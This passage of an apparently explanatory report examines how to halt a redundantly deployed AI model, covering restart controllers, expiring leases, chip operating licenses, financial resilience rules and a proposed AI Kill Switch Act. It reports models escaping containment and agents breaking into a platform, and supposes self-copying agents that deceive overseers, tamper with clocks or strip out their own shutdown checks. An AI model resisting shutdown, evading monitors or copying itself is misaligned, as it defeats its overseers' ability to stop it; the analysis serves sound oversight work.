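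W is 20 minutes, twice d. She could stop the regions one after another all day, and 600 replicas would always be running, enough for the busiest hour.

Suppose three colleagues each delete one region's replicas, at 14:00, 14:01 and 14:02. W is only two minutes, and at 14:02 no replica is running. But the Kubernetes controllers in all three regions are still running, so the whole service is back by 14:12.

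The colleagues could instead cut the power to all three regions at once, which would stop those controllers too. But if the multi-cluster scheduler runs in the owners' office, it will detect that all 900 replicas are missing and may request machines in a fourth region. Even if the scheduler runs in one of the three regions, the records on the disks will still specify 900 replicas, so the service will restart when the power returns. The service will stay down only if somebody changes those records before the controllers can act on them again.

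If the operator first blocks new launches and pauses the software that would recreate deleted replicas, she can delete East's replicas at 14:00, Central's at 15:00 and West's the next morning. The number of replicas can only fall during this time, though West could still serve half of peak demand until its own are deleted.

W also stops mattering if replacements have nowhere left to run. If the operator cuts the power region by region and keeps it off, new replicas can start only in regions she has yet to reach, and they will stop when she cuts the power there. This works only if the owners cannot get machines anywhere else. AWS alone has 39 regions, so few cloud workloads would meet that requirement.

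### Launches already under way

Blocking new launches doesn't stop the ones already under way. If the scheduler requested 20 extra replicas at 13:55 and the operator blocks launches at 14:00, those 20 may already be loading their weights and could be in service by 14:05. Destroying the controller doesn't stop them either, because a machine it has already rented will finish starting without it. The operator therefore has to check again once the slowest launch has had time to finish, which is about 25 minutes after the block, based on the figures in the table.

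Requests can also wait in a queue. An OpenAI outage report describes a protective mechanism that had paused some of the scheduling for the company's models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information, and when the pause ended, they all ran at once. The changes took several copies of the models out of service, and the disruption lasted about 30 minutes. After a halt, such a queue might be full of requests to start copies, so somebody should empty it before lifting the block.

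### The order of a cooperative halt

Suppose again that provider A hosts East and Central, provider B hosts West, and both are willing to help the owner halt the model. A sensible order would be:

| Step | Who acts | What happens if they are late |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List all copies and restart controllers | The owner, with help from both providers | Later steps miss whatever the list leaves out |
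| 2. Block new launches | The owner in its accounts, each provider through quotas | The workload can grow |
| 3. Suspend failover and redeployment | The owner's engineers | Software may reverse the later steps |
| 4. Set the desired numbers to zero | Whoever manages the highest layer | Existing replicas keep running |
| 5. Revoke credentials | The owner and both providers | A program that the list missed can still act |
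| 6. Isolate backups and weights | Whoever manages each store, online or offline | Somebody can rebuild the workload elsewhere |
| 7. Verify that nothing runs | The owner, both providers and preferably an outsider | Nobody knows whether the halt worked |

The list in step 1 has to include the providers' controllers as well as the developer's own software. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, sells a service called Mission Control that monitors the health of customers' clusters. When it detects a fault, it takes machines out of use, moves workloads and starts automatic recovery of jobs.

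Step 2 comes early because it also restrains any controllers missing from the list. It needs two blocks, one on renting machines and one on starting programs on machines the owner already has. Disabling the providers' control planes would be a poor substitute because it would leave the replicas running.

Step 3 covers disaster recovery scripts, automatic promotion of databases, the repository tool and automatic rollback. It shouldn't include the Kubernetes controllers or the multi-cluster scheduler, because they carry out step 4 and can delete the replicas in all three regions within a minute or two. The operator may still prefer to lower the total in stages, for example to check that the command works in East before sending it to Central and West.

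The owner should normally wait until the replicas are gone before revoking credentials, because the software that shuts down the replicas and returns the machines needs credentials of its own. But if the workload is an agent, it makes sense to revoke its keys to outside services immediately, since the agent could use them until its last copy stops.

The operator could also lock the weights before step 6, which would block launches that got past step 2. But finding every backup takes time, particularly if some are on disks in a cabinet, and the operator shouldn't wait for that to stop the running replicas.

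### When one party is late

Suppose provider B responds an hour after provider A. If B has already blocked new launches and is late only in removing its replicas, the only effect is that 300 replicas run for an extra hour. If B is late with the block and the owner has not suspended failover, the scheduler could add 40 replicas there, as in the earlier example.

Blocking late is therefore worse than stopping late, so the operator should usually wait for B's confirmation of the block before deleting anything at A. The 600 replicas at A will keep running while she waits. If the model is doing serious harm, she may reasonably delete them at once and accept that up to 40 new ones could start at B.

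The steps overlap, so one failure, such as an owner responding late, need not undo the halt. If the only engineer who can pause the repository tool is on a flight, the tool would restore the deleted Deployments within five minutes. But if step 2 included a pod quota of zero, Kubernetes would not create the new pods.

### What the service loses while failover is off

Suspending failover also removes protection from any other program that relies on the same settings. If the model shares its DNS failover with the owner's payment system and East loses power during the halt, customers near East can't pay until someone redirects them to Central.

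If automatic promotion is off and the region that holds the database's leader fails, nobody can write to the database until an engineer promotes another copy. This would also block the write that sets the total to zero, so step 4 should follow step 3 within minutes. With automatic rollback off, a stop command that accidentally damages another program stays in effect until somebody notices. If the operator stops files from replicating between regions to isolate the weights, new logs may exist in only one place, and an investigator would want a copy of them first.

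The operator can reduce these risks by suspending failover only for the workload she is halting and asking an engineer to be ready to move other programs by hand. If she can't suspend it for that workload alone, she can turn failover back on as soon as the desired numbers are zero and somebody has stopped the standby copies, but the blocks on launches should stay in place.

### Checking that nothing runs

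In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji list questions to answer before issuing a shutdown order, including how to verify that the intervention worked.

A scheduler's count of zero running copies is weak evidence that the workload has stopped, because the scheduler counts only the copies it manages. Each provider can list the machines in all of the owner's accounts, and it should check every region, including those the owner says it never uses. Neither provider can confirm what is running on the other. Health data can also be late or missing, as it was in AWS's Tokyo region in November 2026, so it is useful to measure power draw as well. Busy accelerators draw much more power than idle ones, and a provider can measure this without relying on any of the workload's own software.

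The blocks can provide some of the best evidence if the operator leaves them in place and records every refused request. The records will show which credential was used in each attempt to start a machine or read the weights, and that credential usually leads to a controller that the list missed. A day without refused requests is stronger evidence than a single count of zero, provided that the records cover every account.

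The operator has to keep checking until the slowest restart mechanism, which may be a weekly scheduled task, has had time to run. She could check after 30 minutes, two hours and eight days. She could also turn one emptied machine back on while the blocks are in place and see whether anything tries to start. This tests whether the workload will stay stopped, which counting the running copies cannot show.

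### How long OpenAI takes to stop a job

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the halt that followed. The company paused its frontier models in the research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Some workloads were still paused in mid-August. Because the company stopped the whole category first, staff didn't have to work out which jobs were dangerous while those jobs were running.

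Staff's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, mentioned earlier, applies when OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity. Even if the company meets both targets, up to an hour could pass before the pause. According to Axios, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, so an hour might have been fast enough in that case.

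On September 20, a model in training got around its network restrictions. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Nearly all of the delay came after detection. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to make a named person responsible for an alert until the job has stopped.

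In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks the models' work across its research clusters. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how this works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the default is to refuse all requests.

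In the timing condition, W for such a system is at most 35 seconds, however many clusters a job uses. That is far below the ten minutes in the example. The system would also refuse a replacement job if it recognized it as the same work. But Control Room cuts off only the model's output, so code that an agent has already started might keep running. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others, according to 凤凰网. The models that serve customers run on a separate, more centralized system, which OpenAI says it can already take offline.

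### How Anthropic withdrew two models

Anthropic received the US government order mentioned earlier at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer at short notice and left its other models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

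Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script still got an answer just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. At 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, it got an error message that the model was not available, with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8 instead. The script tested only one customer's direct connection, so customers who used the model through a cloud provider may have lost access earlier or later.

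Most of that time probably went to legal and business decisions, because the cutoff took no more than about a minute for this customer. If the cutoff had depended on reaching each region separately, some of the script's requests would probably have failed while later ones still succeeded, but the log shows a clean change from success to failure.

The withdrawal is good evidence that an owner can quickly cut off a model's users, but it doesn't show that the models were halted, because Anthropic's statement describes only removing access. The company also kept the means to bring the models back. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that by July 1, the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access.

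### Whether data centers are easy to shut down

Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to shut down a dangerous AI system, partly because they have different obstacles in mind. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider the technical obstacles in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They call shutting down a system confined to data centers "relatively technically straightforward", and they see no technological hurdle to data-center controls such as switches that disable the chips. A system that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop, and they are unsure whether anyone could do it.

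They add that authorities must first find the hardware, which they think could range from easy to effectively impossible. Their short discussion of emergency shutdowns doesn't cover failover or automatic restarts. For the 900-replica service, "straightforward" is fair if the owner cooperates, since one change to the scheduler's total can stop three regions. It is too optimistic for an outsider who knows only three addresses, because although switching off each building may be simple, the outsider must also meet the timing condition or find the controllers.

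Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University, concentrate on law and institutions. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system fast enough. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder and give a reason why each step might fail:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
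|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and revoked credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutdown of the building | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
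| 5. Forced disconnection from networks | Network companies, data center operator | One missed connection is enough, and legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They think a court order to the companies involved is a more realistic way to force a shutdown, though a slow one. They have in mind a moderately dangerous system, since officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization.

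This is compatible with what Barnett and colleagues write, because a technically easy task can still be slow for legal reasons. The drone strikes in the UAE offer a small test of both views. The fire department cut a building's grid power and also turned off its generators, which a grid operator can't do, but this didn't stop workloads that had copies elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can set themselves up on other computers faster than people can detect them and issue an order, because cutting the power would probably not work against those. A workload with ordinary failover software can meet this description without a capable AI. In the example, the software can replace lost replicas in 10 to 24 minutes, and a court order would take much longer. In the report's main scenario, the agent runs at one rented site. If its owner had added a standby in another city, cutting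 the power at the first site would have started the standby.

A court could avoid this by ordering the owner to disable restarts before anyone cuts the power. The steps are the same as in the cooperative halt, except that the court compels the owner to act, and the speed of the power cut no longer matters. This approach fails if the owner stalls or has lost control of the system, which is the situation that worries Colgan and colleagues most.

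According to the CSET article, a kill switch can work at many levels, from a single chip to the network, and at each level some organization has technical control. The article calls this organization the "intervention owner", and it may not be the developer. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to identify where the incident comes from, choose the least disruptive measure that will stop it, and find out how to contact whoever controls that measure. Blocking some network addresses may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and much more coordination.

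This is sound advice for a redundant workload, but a broader measure isn't necessarily more effective. Cutting the power to East would disrupt every customer in the region and leave 600 replicas running. Setting the scheduler's total to zero would stop all 900 and affect only the model. The workload's owner controls that setting, which is the best measure on both counts, so officials would do well to know whom to call there before an incident. If the owner can't or won't act, the two providers control the next best measures, and officials would have to coordinate them.

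### When the workload can start copies of itself

The restart controllers described so far are separate programs that the operator can pause while the model keeps running. But if an agent can rent machines and read its own weights, each running copy is also a restart controller. The operator then can't disable all restarts before she begins stopping copies, because any copy still running may be able to start another.

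Stopping the regions in the right order then no longer makes up for stopping them slowly. W has to be shorter than the time a copy needs to establish a new one, and the operator has to reach every copy, because one remaining copy could rebuild the rest. A gradual shutdown would also give the remaining copies time to react. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive the people who would order the shutdown or falsify the data they rely on, so the list from step 1 might also be wrong.

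The operator can again choose the order in which to stop regions only if something outside the agent's control can prevent new copies. A provider might refuse all new machines for the accounts involved, or a storage system might block access to the weights. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check customers' identities more strictly, so that a rogue system has trouble renting machines under a false name. These measures have to be in place beforehand. If the agent already has credentials that nobody knows about, the measures may not cover every account it can use, and the operator can't be sure that stopping the regions one at a time is safe.

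## Permission to run that expires unless renewed

Every halt described so far depends on somebody reaching the right scheduler, provider or copy. A lease removes that requirement because it is permission that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. A replica that needs a lease to run will stop when renewals end, even if the operator doesn't know where it is.

### Leases on files, leadership and access

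In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the lease as a way to keep copies of files consistent. Workstations stored local copies of files from a shared server, and a change on the server could leave those copies out of date. A lease was the server's promise that, for a limited time, it would not change a file without first asking the workstation that held the lease.

In one of their examples, a workstation fetches a program and receives a 10-second lease on it. Until the lease expires, the workstation can use its local copy without contacting the server. After that, it must renew the lease first. When someone installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change.

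The server thus learns from the passage of time alone that the missing workstation no longer relies on its copy. This works only if the clocks are reasonably accurate. If the workstation's clock runs slow, or the server's runs fast, the workstation may go on using a lease that the server considers expired. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. The workstation therefore subtracts a safety margin:

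usable lease = lease length − message delay − clock allowance

If the server expresses the lease as a duration, the two clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as neither drifts by more than a known amount.

Engineers also use leases to elect leaders. The leader of a group of servers might hold a 15-second lease and renew it every few seconds. If the leader loses contact with the other servers, it stops acting as leader when the lease runs out. The others wait slightly longer before they choose a replacement by majority vote.

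A short-lived credential is a lease on access. The identity system signs a statement that names a program and an expiry time, and other services can check the signature and the time themselves. The identity system cuts the program off by not signing another statement. But a model already in memory may not need its credential to keep running.

### A replica that stops itself

To control execution, the lease has to be tied to the running program. Each replica gets its lease from a separate program, the issuer, and follows a few rules:

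```
before loading the weights: request a lease of length L
if no lease arrives: do not start
when half of L has passed: request a renewal, and keep trying
when a renewal arrives: count a new L from the time of the request
when L runs out: stop
```

Counting from the time of the request takes care of message delay, because the issuer can only have granted the renewal later. Two uncertainties remain, the replica's clock and the time it needs to shut down:

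longest running time after the last renewal = L + clock error + time to stop

Suppose leases last 10 minutes, the clock error is at most 10 seconds, and a replica takes up to 30 seconds to stop, which is the default limit in Kubernetes. If the issuer grants its last renewal at 14:00, every replica will have stopped by 14:10:40.

This formula includes neither the number of regions nor the speed of the restart controllers. A replacement replica gets no lease and cannot start, so the operator doesn't have to stop the regions faster than software can replace their replicas. But the controllers will keep trying to start replicas, and the service would return if the issuer resumed granting leases. Resuming must therefore require a human decision, and the operator should set the desired number of replicas to zero before anyone makes that decision.

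Leases also change the effect of a network cut. Unplugging a machine in East could otherwise leave a 301st replica running where nobody could manage it, but with a 10-minute lease that replica stops by itself. If the operator couldn't sign in to West at all, she could halt its 300 replicas by cutting their connection to the issuer. The cut has to separate them from every issuer, though. If West had its own issuer, the replicas there could keep renewing their leases after the region was disconnected.

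Gray and Cheriton assumed that clocks go wrong by accident. But a person who controls a machine, or an agent with administrator rights on it, could set its clock back on purpose. The replica can measure the lease more safely with a counter that only moves forward and that ordinary software cannot change.

### Ten minutes or 24 hours

If the 900 replicas renew when half of the lease has passed, and their renewals are spread evenly over time, the two lease lengths compare as follows:

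| Lease | Renewals per second | First replicas stop after | Last replica stops within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes 40 seconds |
| 24 hours | 0.02 | 12 hours | 24 hours 40 seconds |

The issuer can easily handle three small requests a second, so the load is no reason to prefer long leases. With 10-minute leases, all 900 replicas keep running for about five minutes after renewals end, and then three stop every second. With 24-hour leases, all 900 keep running for half a day, and then 75 stop every hour. The service could still meet peak demand 16 hours after the operator decided to halt it.

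A 24-hour lease is therefore far too slow for an emergency, but it limits how long a forgotten copy can run. The operator can delete every replica she can reach and leave the rest to expire. At the other extreme, OpenAI's Control Room works much like a lease of at most 35 seconds.

### When the issuer fails

A replica cannot distinguish an issuer that is withholding renewal from one that has broken down. A lease can enforce a halt only if the replica fails closed, meaning it stops in both cases. An accidental outage of the issuer can then take down the whole service. If the replica instead fails open and keeps running, cutting the network would let it run indefinitely.

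With renewals at half time, an outage shorter than half the lease stops nothing, and one longer than the whole lease stops everything. The table applies this to five outages described earlier, on the assumption that the issuer was unavailable throughout:

| Outage | Approximate length | With 10-minute leases | With 24-hour leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 25 minutes | All 900 stop | None stop |
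| AWS's DynamoDB, October 2025 | Over 2.5 hours | All 900 stop | None stop |
| Facebook, October 2021 | 5.5 hours | All 900 stop | None stop |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Over 8 hours | All 900 stop | None stop |
| AWS machine launches, October 2025 | 14 hours | All 900 stop | 150 stop |

These were unusually large outages, and an issuer wouldn't necessarily depend on the part that failed. But 10-minute leases would also be vulnerable to many smaller faults.

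Renewing more often helps a little. If replicas renewed every minute, they could survive an outage of about nine minutes instead of five, but the issuer would have to handle 15 renewals a second. However often they renew, they cannot survive an outage longer than the lease, and a halt can take at least as long as the lease. An owner who wants the service to survive an eight-hour issuer outage must therefore accept that an unreachable replica could run for more than eight hours after a halt begins.

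Most owners would rather have several issuers. Suppose there are n issuers and a replica needs signatures from k of them to renew:

issuers that can fail = n − k

issuers that must refuse to halt the workload = n − k + 1

| Issuers | Signatures needed | Issuers that can fail | Issuers that must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Every issuer the owner adds for reliability under the same signature rule is another one the operator has to stop. The number of signatures required also matters. If the service has three issuers and needs one signature, a single issuer she cannot reach will keep it running. With five issuers and three required signatures, the service is just as reliable, but she can halt it even if two issuers are out of reach.

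The issuers are also an ordinary redundant workload, so if she deletes one, a restart controller may bring it back. It is better to leave them running and record a decision to refuse renewal in a database they all consult. Even if she has to handle each one separately, five issuers are far easier to find than 900 replicas.

### Where to enforce the lease

The check can run in several places, and they differ in what they can stop:

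| Place | What stops at expiry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The program | The replica | Anyone who can edit the program can remove the check |
| The scheduler | Replicas it can reach | Its stop orders cannot reach a disconnected machine |
| The machine | The programs its supervisor controls | An administrator can turn the check off |
| The chip | All work on the chip | It also stops other customers' programs |

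A check in the program is the easiest kind to add. It doesn't stop someone who steals the weights from running them, because the thief can use different software. An agent that can edit its own program might also remove the check.

A lease enforced by the scheduler fails during a network cut, when the lease should be most useful, although schedulers seem a natural place for it because they already start and stop replicas.

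A supervisor on each machine can stop the replica without outside help, and an agent confined to a container would find the supervisor harder to change. If the supervisor crashes, the model might keep running unchecked. A hardware timer can prevent this by switching the machine off if the supervisor stops resetting the timer.

Wherever the check runs, it has to control the program itself, unlike the server leases that expired at AWS in October 2025. A lease that elects a leading controller wouldn't be enough either, because when it expires, the controller stops issuing commands but the programs it started keep running.

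### Operating licenses for AI chips

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposes building the check into the chip. A security module on every high-performance data center AI chip would keep the chip from running unless its firmware, the software built into it, was up to date. Where the rules required an operating license, the chip would also need a current one, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

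CNAS mainly had export controls in mind, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its license expired. Knight (2024) reported in Wired that a regulator could also cut off AI training by refusing to issue a new license.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that companies could install as a firmware update. A license is a small signed file that allows one chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles, the basic steps of its operation. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is new, and counts down the cycles as it runs. When the count reaches zero, it halts and looks for another license. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

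Stockpiling licenses could make a halt take much longer than the length of one license. An owner who had saved ten one-week licenses could use the chip for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they grant more.

The second is memory, because the chip has to record permanently which licenses it has used and may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each license takes one bit and 100 bits have to last five years, each license must cover about 18 days. A chip without enough memory could instead send a new random number with every request and accept only a license signed for that number.

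*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the second method into the hardware. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control an essential function of the chip, such as addition. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100. When a block's allowance reached zero, it would stop its part of the chip. Petrie chose this design because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

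The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. After a power cut, the example's replicas therefore could not run again until somebody granted new licenses, even if Kubernetes tried to restart them.

However, the license covers a chip, not a workload. If a regulator refused to renew the licenses for East's chips, every customer's programs on them would stop. Failover software would then move the model's traffic to Central and West, as it does when any region goes offline. To halt only the 900 replicas, the regulator would need licenses that name the workload. Petrie mentions licenses for specific model weights as a possible extension, but the design doesn't include them.

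### How close the chips are

CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could build adequate security in 18 months to four years. In 2024, Petrie thought the firmware version might be ready within a year, because public documents suggested the H100 already had the necessary security features.

Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and judged that hardware off-switches and remote disablement still need research and development. Ansari rated cloud providers' power to suspend accounts as usable now. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to data-center controls, but they rate the readiness of controls inside chips as low, which by their definition means that not even working prototypes exist.

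Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about one design, which adds a secure processor to existing chips. They think engineers could develop and test it in less than two years, but say that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research.

Industry statements are an uncertain guide to what is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called proposed rules for tracking chips' locations "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says that NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told him it could track its chips. NVIDIA did not comment. Tracking a chip is also simpler than making it stop, so Foster's account is little evidence of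 whether expiring licenses are feasible.

Ansari cites an estimate that wide deployment of the new chips would take four more years after development ends. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system during that time. If West still used older chips, its 300 replicas would keep running after the licenses in East and Central had expired. For the next few years, leases enforced by software on cooperating providers' machines are more realistic.

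### Tampering, false shutdowns and concentrated power

A chip's owner physically possesses it and may have years to defeat the lock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering among the unsolved problems. Petrie replies that redundancy would work against the attacker here, who would have to disable most of the thousands of security blocks without damaging the chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against known attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage.

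Ansari argues that for companies and criminal groups, the lock only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state with a specialized laboratory could probably open individual chips, but not thousands, and inspectors could look for traces of the attempt. States pose a greater danger if they secretly add a flaw during design or manufacture, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

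An attacker could also target the licenses instead of the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns of forged licenses, and anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could produce any number of valid licenses. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Chips could also stop when they shouldn't. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* objects that kill switches "create single points of failure". Petrie's analysis supports the concern, since an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places and making licenses valid for days, so that staff have time to restore a broken connection or deliver licenses on storage devices. This is a reasonable defense against accidents, but multi-day licenses also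 mean that a halt could take days.

Ansari describes a gentler alternative from RAND in which a chip without a license falls to 1% of its normal performance. All 900 replicas together would do about as much work as nine normally do. Users would still have a serious outage, but the workload would not have halted, because every copy would keep running.

NVIDIA also compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from the 1990s that had built-in government access and in which researchers found basic flaws. CNAS (2024) had already argued that hardware controls can be good or bad depending on their design, and gave the security module in Apple's phones as a good example. CNAS says that operating licenses don't require secret monitoring or a back door. That addresses concerns about spying better than concerns about control, since whoever issues the licenses can still switch off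 other people's chips.

Ansari considers this political objection harder to overcome than the technical ones. A few countries, above all the United States, would gain power over computers everywhere, and many others would refuse to accept it. One proposed remedy is to require signatures from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. But if every government must sign each license, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing, which makes the problem worse. If three signatures out of five were enough, no single government could stop the chips, but an emergency halt would require three governments to agree.

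## Laws that require redundancy and proposals that require an off switch

Leases and off switches make a workload easier to halt, but the law requires banks, clearing houses and exchanges to keep working through technical failures. Lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento now want AI developers to be able to shut down their models when officials order it. A bank that uses such a model could have to keep a service running after officials order the model shut down.

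### What resilience rules demand

The main rules for financial firms come from the EU, the UK and two international committees of central banks and securities regulators:

| Rules | Who must comply | Main demand | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | 20 kinds of financial firm | Backups, recovery plans, tests and exit plans | Applies since January 17, 2025 |
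| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers, exchanges, payment firms | Keep disruption within limits the firm has set | Fully in effect since March 31, 2025 |
| Principles for financial market infrastructures | Payment systems, clearing houses, securities depositories | Plan to resume critical systems within two hours | In use since 2012, through national rules |

DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), is the most detailed of the three. Its article on backups, *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* (2022), is meant to achieve "minimum downtime, limited disruption and loss". Firms must set an RTO and an RPO for each function and test their recovery plans at least once a year. All but the smallest firms must also keep spare computing capacity and practice switching to it. Securities depositories need a second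 processing site, far enough from the first to face different risks.

DORA also requires firms to have and test an exit plan for every outside technology service that supports a critical function. The plan has to cover how the firm would move the work to another supplier or do it in-house.

Regulators supervise some of the suppliers directly. EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of critical providers on November 18, 2025. The list named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Most are cloud, telecom, data center and IT services companies. The criteria include how easily customers could replace a provider, according to PwC Legal. Each provider must name a legal entity as its contact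 and pay annual fees, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The list did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, so if a bank used Claude through AWS, the list covered AWS but not Anthropic.

DORA also lets national regulators, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical provider's service until the provider deals with the risks the regulators have identified. The service keeps running for everyone else.

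The UK rules are less specific about technology. A firm identifies its important business services, such as letting customers withdraw cash, and sets an impact tolerance for each, the most disruption it considers tolerable. It must be able to stay within that tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The regulators let the firm choose how to do this, whether with a second region, a second supplier or staff working by phone.

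The two-hour standard has the strictest time limit. Under the international principles, a clearing house, which guarantees both sides of a trade, should plan for a second site, restore its critical systems within two hours and complete settlement by the end of the day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which fills in DORA's technical details, limits the recovery time for a clearing house's critical functions to two hours.

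### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, and has not become law. The sponsor's draft, dated July 13, covers companies that offer an AI system to others online if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million.

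Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the secretary issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term includes unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Officials could therefore act before a model had caused harm on that scale or started any copies of itself.

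An order would then follow this procedure:

| Stage | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Homeland Security | Before the order |
| Carry out the order, preserve the weights and activity records, notify users, confirm completion | The company | As soon as practicable |
| Verify by audit, remote data or inspection | Secretary | After the confirmation, with no set time |
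| Ask for reconsideration, while the order stays in force | The company | 48 hours after the order |
| Decide on that request, with silence counting as refusal | Secretary | Five days after the request |
| Ask a federal appeals court for review | The company | 60 days after the order |

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the part on emergency orders. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so a fine of $20 million a day would be severe. It might not be severe for the largest developers, since Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud providers alone average about $93 million a day. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order may be a stronger threat than the fine.

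The bill takes some account of people who depend on the model. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider a graduated approach, which could begin with slowing the model down or disabling one of its capabilities. Another option is to move operations that depend on the model to "a backup system or an earlier version". The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. However, this duty applies to writing the rules, and for an actual order the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

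### What the bill leaves out

The draft does not mention failover, automatic restarts or copies held by other parties, and it doesn't define "shut down". In the earlier example, the repository tool had East's deleted service running again 11 minutes after the operator saw a count of zero. A company in that position could send the secretary a truthful confirmation and be in violation minutes later. The audit would catch this only if the auditors kept watching long enough.

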